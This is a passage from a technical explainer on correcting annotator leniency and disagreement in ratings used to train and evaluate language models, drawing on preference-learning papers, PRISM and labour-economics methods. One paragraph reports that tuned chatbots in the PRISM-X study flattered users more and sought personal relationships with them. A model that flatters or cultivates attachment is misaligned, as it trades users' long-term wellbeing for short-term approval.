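| Excellent answer to an ordinary question | A | 9 | 7 |
| Mediocre answer to an ordinary question | A | 6 | 4 |
| Safe refusal | B | 8 | 10 |
| Answer with some dangerous detail | B | 3 | 5 |
| Full dangerous instructions | B | 1 | 3 |

If the team keeps answers labelled 5 or higher for fine-tuning, centring removes the mediocre but harmless answer and adds the one with dangerous detail. If B were 1 point harsher than A, the right correction would narrow the gap between their labels by 1 point, but centring narrows it by 4.

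An annotator's leniency doesn't affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt, as long as that annotator scored all of them. The refusal still scores 7 points higher than the dangerous instructions. A team that doesn't trust its annotators' scales can therefore convert the ratings into comparisons between answers that the same annotator scored for the same prompt.

Converting ratings to comparisons loses how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not hear about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users rate advice about the grant 5 and other advice 6, while the remaining 20% rate them 10 and 4. Advice about the grant has the higher average rating, 6.0 to 5.6, but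 loses 80% of comparisons.

Regression on ratings ranks answers by average rating. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons instead ranks them by their *Borda count*, the average probability of beating another answer. They also prove that no method can always recover the average-rating order from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Ratings preserve the intensity of preferences only if people use the scale the same way. If the low-income students had expressed the same preference more cautiously, with ratings of 7 and 6, the grant would also lose on average rating, 5.4 to 6.0. Neither format avoids the problem, so the choice depends on whether a team worries more about differences in scale use or about losing strong minority preferences.

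### Models that give each annotator their own standard

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) presents a model that learns how individual annotators judge, using one shared network to read the text and a separate output layer for each annotator. The model is trained on yes-or-no labels, where leniency doesn't cancel out. On posts labelled for hate speech, the majority vote of the separate outputs predicted the annotators' majority label slightly better than a standard model did (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 59.5 against 57.3).

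The separate outputs need many labels from each annotator. On a second dataset, the method did worse than the standard model on four of six emotions. Some of the 82 annotators had fewer than 100 training labels, and some had never marked a particular emotion. With only the 53 annotators who had more than 1,000 labels, the method did better on four of the six, though most of the differences could be noise.

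*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) represents each annotator by a learned vector, a list of numbers that summarises how the person tends to judge. The model combines it with vectors for the comment and for the annotator's demographic groups, so that predictions for someone with few labels can draw on labels from similar people. The user chooses a "jury", such as six men and six women, and the model predicts its verdict. Predictions of individual jurors' toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a model that does not distinguish between jurors. Differences in leniency may account for part of that gain, since Gordon and colleagues note that in earlier work, adding one constant per annotator made predictions far more accurate.

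*Distributional preference learning*, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, doesn't use annotators' identities. It estimates a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$ for each answer's reward, with

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread means that something missing from the text affects people's choices. They tested it on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The text accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in reward when they trained on each part alone, but only 53% when they combined the parts. Scoring answers by a pessimistic estimate from another version of the model then cut the share of cases where it preferred a harmful answer to a safe one from 25%, for a standard reward model, to 13%.

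The method doesn't identify which annotators disagreed, and it can miss disagreement altogether. If one annotator judges all the medical prompts and prefers short answers, while another judges all the travel prompts and prefers long ones, the judgments within each topic look unanimous, and the model learns that medical answers should be short.

Poddar and colleagues' *variational preference learning* infers a vector from several of a person's choices and uses it to predict that person's other choices. They tested it on two simulated users, one who preferred helpful answers and one who preferred honest ones, keeping only pairs on which the two disagreed. A pooled model was right 50% of the time and their method 75%. Because the users disagreed on every pair, a pooled model could hardly do better than 50%, so the test shows that the method can tell two users apart but not how much it would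 help with ordinary data.

The inferred rewards also had very different scales for different users. Poddar and colleagues replaced each reward with the probability that the answer would beat other answers in the data. This is a form of per-rater normalization, but it avoids the usual problem caused by raters judging different sets of outputs if every user's probabilities are computed against the same set of comparison answers.

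### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods mostly try to learn about a person from less data. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) treats each person's reward as a weighted mix of a few shared reward functions, so only the weights differ between people. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses a person's past choices to write a description of them, then adds it to the reward model's prompt. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains a reward model to adapt quickly to a new person. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group, which worked better than modelling either the majority or each individual.

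Whether such models can separate an annotator's habits from the prompts that person saw depends on the overlap in the data:

| Method | Overlap | Can it separate annotator from prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs (Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues) | About 3 annotators per post, each with thousands of posts | Mostly, for the kinds of posts the annotator labelled |
| Jury learning | 5 annotators per comment, most with 20 comments | Partly, with help from the text |
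| Distributional preference learning | None needed | No |
| Variational preference learning | Simulated users answering from one pool of questions | Yes in these tests |
| Reward factorization | 50 simulated users per pair of answers | Yes, for the simulated users |
| Adapting to a new person (*One Adapts to Any*) | On PRISM, about 6 conversations per person | Not on PRISM without further assumptions |
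| Groups of annotators (*Beyond Majority Voting*) | Enough shared items to measure agreement | Only where different groups labelled the same items |

Grouping annotators by agreement may also separate them by leniency. Two annotators who rank posts identically but draw the line for "hateful" in different places will disagree on many yes-or-no labels and may end up in different groups.

Another weakness of the jury data is that the same five raters labelled a whole batch of 20 comments, as Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. If those five labelled nothing else, they share no comments with other raters, and only the text can help the model tell harsh raters from toxic comments.

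Pandita and colleagues studied how annotators affect a test of whether one model beats another. They didn't build a reward model or estimate anyone's leniency. They simulated many repeats of the test by redrawing items and raters from real data. The better model matched the human raters, and the worse one had 30% of its responses changed at random. With 5,000 ratings from DICES, the chatbot safety dataset described earlier, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when they drew new raters for every item and 0.045 when they kept the same raters across items. For the toxicity comments, keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500. Treating the labels as independent overstates the evidence because one harsh rater affects many labels.

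### PRISM, where people chose their own topics

PRISM is a hard test for all of these methods. In this dataset, about 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models. Each person was asked to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. They wrote their own prompts and rated up to four models' answers to the opening prompt of each conversation.

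The topics depended partly on who was asking. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did. Of the estimated links between topics and identities, 11% were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%.

Participants rated only answers from their own conversations, so a component search would put each participant in a separate group. The 21 models could link these groups, since the average participant rated 14 of the models, but only if each model is equally good on everyone's topics. However, zephyr-7b ranked high in controversial conversations and much lower in unguided ones, while claude-2 did the opposite.

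A rater's leniency still cancels when they compare answers to the same prompt, so a reward model can be trained on PRISM. Separating people's tastes from their topics is harder. Suppose religious participants like answers that quote scripture and ask most of the questions about religion. A model trained on everyone's comparisons may learn to favor scripture in answers to such questions, which suits those participants but not an atheist who asks the same thing. Revealing this mistake requires comparisons from people who ask similar questions but want different answers. PRISM includes some similar questions from different people, such as a cluster of prompts from seven religious and seven irreligious participants asking whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences still differed within clusters like this.

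*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later for a blind comparison of four chatbots. These included an untuned model, one tuned on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences, and one that also had a learned vector for each participant. Everyone rated all four, so each participant's constant leniency cancelled out of the comparisons. On a 100-point scale, the pooled model scored 4.3 points above the untuned one and the personalized model scored 5.8 points above it, so personalization added only about 1.5 points.

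This doesn't mean that people barely differ. As Kirk and colleagues explain, the pooled model can learn preferences associated with certain prompts, so it may already have captured some of the differences between people. Six conversations also provide little information about any one person. Even with ten comparisons, an estimate of how often a person prefers the longer answer would have an error of about 16 percentage points.

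A future PRISM could include an anchor set of prompts and answers shared across raters. The reward factorization study created this kind of overlap by having GPT-4o simulate 50 users for each pair. But simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. In the PRISM-X study, GPT-4o read each participant's profile and conversations and correctly identified their favourite chatbot 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

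### Error to remove or values to represent

Methods for cleaning labels have traditionally looked for one correct label and treated disagreement as error. That makes sense when some annotators miss a false date in an answer. Even opinions contain error. When PRISM-X participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, the one they rated highest was also the one they ranked first only 69% of the time.

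Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues object that questions such as whether a post is hateful often have no single right answer, and that a majority vote discards the judgments of people whose experience matters, such as members of the group the post attacks. Gordon and colleagues argue that every classifier reflects some people's labels, so developers should choose openly whose labels to use. When 18 online moderators chose the makeup of juries of annotators, their choices changed 14% of the toxicity verdicts.

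There are also good reasons not to serve every preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In the PRISM-X study, the tuned models flattered users more and sought more of a personal relationship with them. Participants rewarded both behaviors in the short term, but both may harm them in the long term.

The disagreement matters most for leniency when people judge harm. Suppose 40% of annotators consistently score comments 2 points more toxic than the other 60%. A comment gets 3 from the stricter group and 1 from the rest. The additive model treats the gap as a difference in severity and adjusts both groups' scores to 1.8. With a removal threshold of 2, the comment stays up, and the corrected scores don't show that 40% of annotators would have removed it. This correction is right if the groups only use the scale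 differently, but it erases the stricter group's view if they really do object to more. The scores are identical in both cases, and comparisons can't distinguish them because the gap cancels out, so the team has to ask annotators what they would remove and why.

Several other decisions depend on the same judgment:

- **Whom to recruit.** If differences are errors, skill matters most. If they are values, so does who is in the pool. When Kirk and colleagues let random samples of 100 white Americans choose a model from PRISM, non-white participants were worse off than when the sample was representative.
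- **Whether to drop unusual annotators.** Someone who often disagrees with the rest may be careless or may speak for a minority. Repeated judgments help, because carelessness changes from one occasion to the next and a settled view mostly doesn't.
- **Whether to train one reward model or several.** No single PRISM model was the first choice of more than 45% of Americans in the sample, even when they saw only four models at a time.

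A team can also treat criteria differently, correcting ratings of factual accuracy against trusted answers while reporting the spread of opinion on offensiveness. A model meant to represent the values of two groups of annotators still requires some outputs that both groups rated. Without them, a difference in the comments the groups saw may look like a difference in their values.

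## Testing whether the correction helped and what to report

Every correction rests on assumptions about the raters or their slices, and the corrected scores alone don't show whether those assumptions hold. A team should therefore test the correction on its own ratings, and should choose both the correction and the tests before it sees which system scores highest. Most of the tests need no new ratings.

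### Predicting hidden ratings

To test the correction, an analyst can take a random sample of outputs that more than one rater scored, hide one rating of each, and fit the correction to all the remaining ratings. If raters score several criteria, the analyst should hide all of a rater's scores for that output together, because one overall impression may have produced them.

Suppose B's score is hidden and A's is visible. The raw prediction is simply A's score. The centred prediction adds the difference between the two raters' averages, and the model's prediction adds the estimated difference in their leniency. With a noise SD of 1 and a leniency SD of 0.5, the typical (root-mean-square) errors are:

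| Prediction of B's score | Slice means with SD 0.2 | Slice means with SD 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Centred | 1.44 | 1.81 |
| Model, with 3 other shared outputs | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| Model, with 10 other shared outputs | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| True leniencies known | 1.41 | 1.41 |

A correction fails if it predicts the hidden ratings worse than the raw scores do. Here, centring fails when the slices are very different, and the model fails when A and B share only three other outputs. Even a perfect correction reduces the error by only 11%, because most of the error is noise. A team needs about 70 hidden ratings, spread over many pairs of raters, for an improvement of that size to reach twice its standard error.

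A correction can pass this test and still be wrong. In the earlier escalation example, least squares wrongly makes the first of two equally lenient raters look one point more lenient. Yet it predicts the second rater's scores with a typical error of 1.0, compared with 1.41 for the raw scores, because the hidden ratings come from the same selected outputs. The test also can't detect errors that all the raters share or show how groups with no shared outputs compare.

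### Shuffling the rater labels

Any correction based on estimated leniency will change some rankings, even if all the raters are equally lenient. To estimate how many changes noise alone would produce, an analyst can randomly swap which rater gave which score within each shared output, refit the correction, and count the changes in the ranking, repeating the process a thousand times. Swapping raters only within an output keeps the design and every output's raw average the same.

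For two raters, a shuffle randomly flips the sign of the difference between their scores on each output. Suppose they share 20 outputs, A scores 0.6 points higher on average, and the differences have a root-mean-square size of 1.5. Across shuffles, the average difference then has an SD of 0.34, and about 7% of shuffles give a gap of at least 0.6 in either direction, so the observed gap is weak evidence that A is more lenient.

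The test would suit the research funding competition that MacKay and colleagues analysed, in which least squares would have changed four of the ten winners. If shuffled labels typically changed three or four winners too, there would be little reason to prefer the new list. (The test doesn't work for centring, because outputs with one rater keep their labels and still affect that rater's average.)

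If the real labels change the ranking much more than shuffled ones do, the raters probably differ in leniency, but the estimates may still be too noisy to use. In exam simulations by Yeates and McCray, for example, adjustment slightly increased the error when the two schools were equally strict overall. When the noise in single scores was halved, adjustment reduced the error by 14%.

Applying only the large adjustments may not make the correction safe. Yeates and McCray looked for a minimum size above which at least 80% of adjusted scores became more accurate. Adjustments of about 3–4% of the scale or more met that target when the gap between schools was 20% of the scale, but no minimum size met it when there was no gap.

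### Removing a system, and checking against trusted scores

In Knowles's removal test, which works for any correction, the team deletes one system's ratings, refits, and checks whether the other systems change order. Some changes will come from having less data, so the team should also delete the same number of outputs at random and compare. If removing one system causes many more changes than random deletion, that system is probably distorting the others' scores, either through the raters' averages or because some raters treat it differently. Passing the test means little on its own, since raw averages always pass.

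Only a comparison with trusted scores can reveal errors that all the raters share. The team draws a random sample from every slice and has an expert score it without seeing the earlier ratings. The same expert should score all the samples, so that the expert's leniency cancels out when the team compares slices. For each slice, the team then subtracts the average trusted score from the average corrected score. The correction fails if these differences vary from slice to slice by more than chance would explain, or by more than they did before the correction.

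This takes a lot of expert time. With 25 outputs per slice and a noise SD of 1 for both rater and expert, the comparison of two slices has a standard error of 0.4, so the check misses a real gap of 0.8 points about half the time. The sample must also be separate from any scores used to fit the correction. The expert may still have biases that the check can't detect, such as a preference for one system's style.

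### Topic patterns in the residuals

A residual is the part of a score that the model doesn't explain:

$$r_{ij} = y_{ij} - \hat{q}_i - \hat{b}_j$$

To look for leniency that varies by topic, average each rater's residuals within each topic. Suppose A and B share 20 medical and 20 travel answers. A scores 1 point higher than B on the medical answers, and the two agree on travel. Least squares estimates a constant gap of 0.5, which leaves these average residuals:

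| | Medical | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Rater B | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The pattern shows that one constant per rater isn't enough, but not whether A is generous on medical answers or B is harsh on them. If a third rater, C, scores the same outputs and agrees with B, the medical residuals become +0.33 for A and −0.17 for each of the others, so A stands out. But with enough data, a significance test would also flag B and C for a pattern that A caused.

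Wind (2023), in *A sequential approach to detecting differential rater functioning*, calls such false flags artificial and notes that sparse designs can make them worse. A sequential procedure, adapted from methods for finding biased test questions, was more accurate in Wind's simulations. Making many comparisons also causes false flags. Ten raters and five topics give 50 averages, and two or three of them will look significant at the 5% level by chance.

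This check can't test a rater who saw only one topic. Least squares sets each rater's leniency so that their residuals average zero. If A scored only medical answers, A's medical residuals average zero even if A is especially harsh on medicine, because $\hat{b}_A$ absorbs that harshness. Giving A some outputs on other topics that other raters also score would fix this.

Simulations suggest that constant leniency is fairly easy to detect in sparse data. In *Detecting Rater Effects under Rating Designs with Varying Levels of Missingness*, Stafford, Wolfe and colleagues (2018) simulated scoring in which only some work had a second rater. Missing ratings barely affected the detection of severe raters and raters with central tendency, and false alarms and misses were both rare. In *The Effects of Incomplete Rating Designs in Combination With Rater Effects*, Wind and Jones (2019) could detect leniency,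 severity and central tendency in three kinds of linked design, including one with anchors. How well each statistic worked depended on the design and on the share of raters who had the problem.

Leniency towards particular groups or topics is harder to detect, because only the shared outputs in that category provide evidence of it. *Detecting Rater Biases in Sparse Rater-Mediated Assessment Networks* (2021) found that such bias could be detected, but that sensitivity varied across designs. *Does Sparseness Matter?* (Wind, Jones and Grajeda, 2023) compared the many-facet Rasch model with generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores among its sources, and found that the Rasch model revealed central tendency and bias more readily. Correcting raters' scores takes more shared outputs than detecting unusual raters, because it requires measuring how unusual they are.

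### Whether strict raters got weaker work

Centring and hierarchical models can both give badly wrong results when leniency and slice quality are linked. One way to check for this link is to fit a least-squares model, average the estimated qualities in each rater's slice, and correlate those averages with the estimated leniencies. A positive correlation would mean that strict raters got weaker work.

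Thin overlap biases this correlation downwards because an error in a rater's estimated leniency causes the opposite error in the estimated quality of outputs that only this rater scored. If the model overestimates the rater's leniency by 0.3, it underestimates the quality of each of those outputs by 0.3.

Suppose leniency and slice quality both have an SD of 0.5, and their true correlation is +0.40. Slices are large, nearly all their outputs have one rater, and the noise SD is 1. If each rater also scored $k$ shared outputs whose quality we know well, the estimated leniency has an error variance of $v = 1/k$, and the expected correlations are roughly:

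| Shared outputs per rater | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.22 |
| 10 | 0.00 |
| 20 | +0.17 |
| 100 | +0.35 |

With five shared outputs per rater, a team would conclude that strict raters got *better* work.

Labour economists worked for years on the same problem. Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999), in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, split the pay of over a million French workers at more than 500,000 firms into a worker part and a firm part. Firms correspond to raters, workers to outputs, and workers who change firms to outputs scored by more than one rater. Many later studies found correlations between the two parts that were near zero or negative, although economists had expected highly paid workers to gather at high-paying firms.

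Andrews, Gill and colleagues (2008), in *High wage workers and low wage firms*, derived formulas for the bias, which they called *limited mobility bias*, and showed that it grows as fewer workers move. They then demonstrated it with German social security records in *High Wage Workers Match with High Wage Firms* (2012), keeping the same establishments and varying the share of workers in the data from 10% to 100%. With fewer than five movers per establishment, the estimated correlation was negative in all three states they studied. With more than 25, it was between 0.2 and 0.3.

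Adding only workers who never changed jobs didn't raise the correlation at all. For ratings, this means that adding outputs that each have only one rater won't remove the bias.

The simplest correction uses the error variance, $v$. In the example, we add $v$ to the covariance and subtract it from both variances. With five shared outputs per rater, the estimated covariance is −0.10 and each variance is 0.45. Since $v$ is 0.20, the corrected covariance is 0.10 and each corrected variance is 0.25, which give the true correlation of 0.40.

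This requires a good estimate of the noise, and the usual version assumes that every score is equally noisy. Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten (2019), in *Leave-out Estimation of Variance Components*, drop that assumption by estimating a separate noise variance for each observation:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2_{ij} = y_{ij}\,(y_{ij} - \hat{y}_{ij}^{\,-})$$

Here $\hat{y}_{ij}^{\,-}$ is the score predicted by a model fitted to all the other scores. That prediction can't contain the noise in $y_{ij}$, so on average the product equals the variance of that noise. Each estimate is very rough and may be negative, but the correction adds up thousands of them. Estimating the variance separately for each score suits ratings, because some raters are much noisier than others.

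In wage data from north-east Italy, the uncorrected correlations were slightly negative for both younger and older workers. The equal-noise correction brought them close to zero, and the leave-out correction raised them to 0.21 for younger workers and 0.27 for older workers. The leave-out correction requires every firm to stay connected after any one mover is removed, which excluded about half the firms. When Kline and colleagues required stronger connections, the correlation for older workers fell to 0.18. In a rating study, the leave-out estimate would likewise describe only the well-connected raters.

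*How Much Should we Trust Estimates of Firm Effects and Worker Sorting?* (Bonhomme, Holzheu and colleagues, 2022) also found a positive link after correction in all five countries it analysed, and different methods gave broadly similar results.

A team with few shared outputs can at least check for the bias. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026), in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects*, recommend starting with well-connected firms, deleting a growing share of the movers, and plotting the estimate at each step. With ratings, we would randomly delete second ratings. If the correlation falls steadily as the overlap shrinks, the estimate from the full data is probably too low too. The free R package *LeaveOutKSS* (CRAN, 2026) runs the leave-out correction and finds the connected data it requires.

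Shrinkage is an alternative. *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* uses it to avoid limited mobility bias, but this biases estimates towards the overall average. *Optimal Estimation of Two-Way Effects under Limited Mobility* (2025) adds a setting for the correlation between the two kinds of effect. The hierarchical models described earlier fix that correlation at zero, which is the assumption a team would want to test here.

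### When groups of raters share no outputs

When two groups of raters have no link, we can't tell from their ratings which group is more lenient, but we can still calculate how large the difference in leniency would have to be to change the conclusion.

Let $\delta$ be the unknown amount by which group 1 is more lenient than group 2. Suppose group 1 scored a share $p_M$ of system M's outputs and $p_N$ of system N's. If M leads N by $g$ when we treat the groups as equally lenient, its lead after allowing for the offset is

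$$g - (p_M - p_N)\,\delta$$

and the ranking reverses at

$$\delta^* = \frac{g}{p_M - p_N}$$

Suppose M leads N by 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and group 1 scored 80% of M's outputs and 30% of N's. The ranking reverses if $\delta$, the number of points by which group 1 is more lenient, exceeds 0.6. If the lead's standard error is 0.1, its 95% interval already includes zero once $\delta$ reaches about 0.2.

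Gaps of 0.6 points, or 6.7% of the scale's range, do occur in practice, so M's lead is uncertain. Yeates and McCray list gaps between groups of examiners of 5.7% to 7.1% of the scale in three medical exams, including the two at Keele, and 16.3% in the four-school exam. They also cite a study in which medical schools set pass standards up to 25 percentage points apart for the same questions.

A lead of 1.5 points would reverse only at an offset of 3 points, or 33% of the scale. That is larger than any of these gaps between groups of people, but about as large as the widest spread among Sunkavalli's AI judges on the English essays.

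Gaps between individual raters are a poor guide to gaps between groups, because individual differences partly average out. If leniency has an SD of 0.5 and each group has ten independent raters, the gap between the groups has an SD of 0.22, so a gap of 0.6 would be unusual. But raters who trained together or follow the same local guidelines aren't independent. The best evidence is a gap measured between similar groups on an earlier project that had shared outputs.

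### Carrying the uncertainty into the final intervals

Published intervals for corrected scores often leave out the uncertainty in the raters' estimated leniencies. This can make the intervals far too narrow, because an error in one rater's estimated leniency affects every output that rater judged and doesn't average out.

Suppose rater A scored 400 outputs from system M and rater B scored 400 from system N, and that output quality and rating noise each have an SD of 1. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.10, which gives a 95% interval of ±0.20. If the gap in leniency is estimated from 20 other outputs that both raters scored, that estimate has a standard error of 0.32. Combining the two errors widens the interval for the corrected difference to ±0.65. Scoring 4,000 outputs per system instead of 400 would only narrow it to ±0.62. Having both raters score more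 of the same outputs would narrow it much more.

With more raters, let $w_j$ be the share of M's outputs that rater $j$ scored minus the share of N's. If the shared outputs are a small part of the data, the variance of the corrected difference is approximately

$$\text{sampling variance} + \sum_j \sum_k w_j w_k\, \text{cov}(\hat{b}_j, \hat{b}_k)$$

When each rater scores the same share of both systems' outputs, every $w_j$ is zero and the second term disappears. Otherwise the covariances matter, because the errors in estimated leniency are correlated between raters who score the same outputs. Kline and colleagues related firms' estimated pay effects to workers' age and firm size. Compared with their standard errors, ones that ignored the covariances by treating the estimates as independent were too small by a factor of at least 2 and, in one case, about 24.

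A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty without a formula. The analyst redraws the outputs at random with replacement, keeping all the ratings of an output together, then refits the whole correction and recalculates the ranking. After a thousand rounds, the spread of each system's scores gives its interval, and the share of rounds in which system M ranks above system N shows how secure their order is. If the conclusion should hold for other raters too, the analyst should also redraw the raters. When only a few outputs link two groups, some rounds will lose the link, a sign that the comparison is too fragile for a bootstrap. For a Bayesian model, the analyst can instead recalculate the ranking for each draw from the posterior distribution.

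None of these intervals covers an unknown offset between disconnected groups. For those, the team should report the interval at several values of $\delta$.

### What to disclose

A published evaluation should include:

- how outputs reached the raters, including any escalation, skipped outputs and refusals
- the number of raters, outputs per rater and shared outputs, and the number of connected groups
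- the version, prompt, settings and dates of use of every AI judge
- the correction, how it fixes the zero point, and what it assumes about the quality of the slices
- raw and corrected rankings side by side, with intervals that include the uncertainty in leniency
- the results of all the checks, including failures, and whether the team chose the correction before seeing the rankings
- for disconnected groups, the offset that would reverse each main conclusion
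- the individual ratings with anonymous rater labels, where privacy allows, so that others can try a different correction
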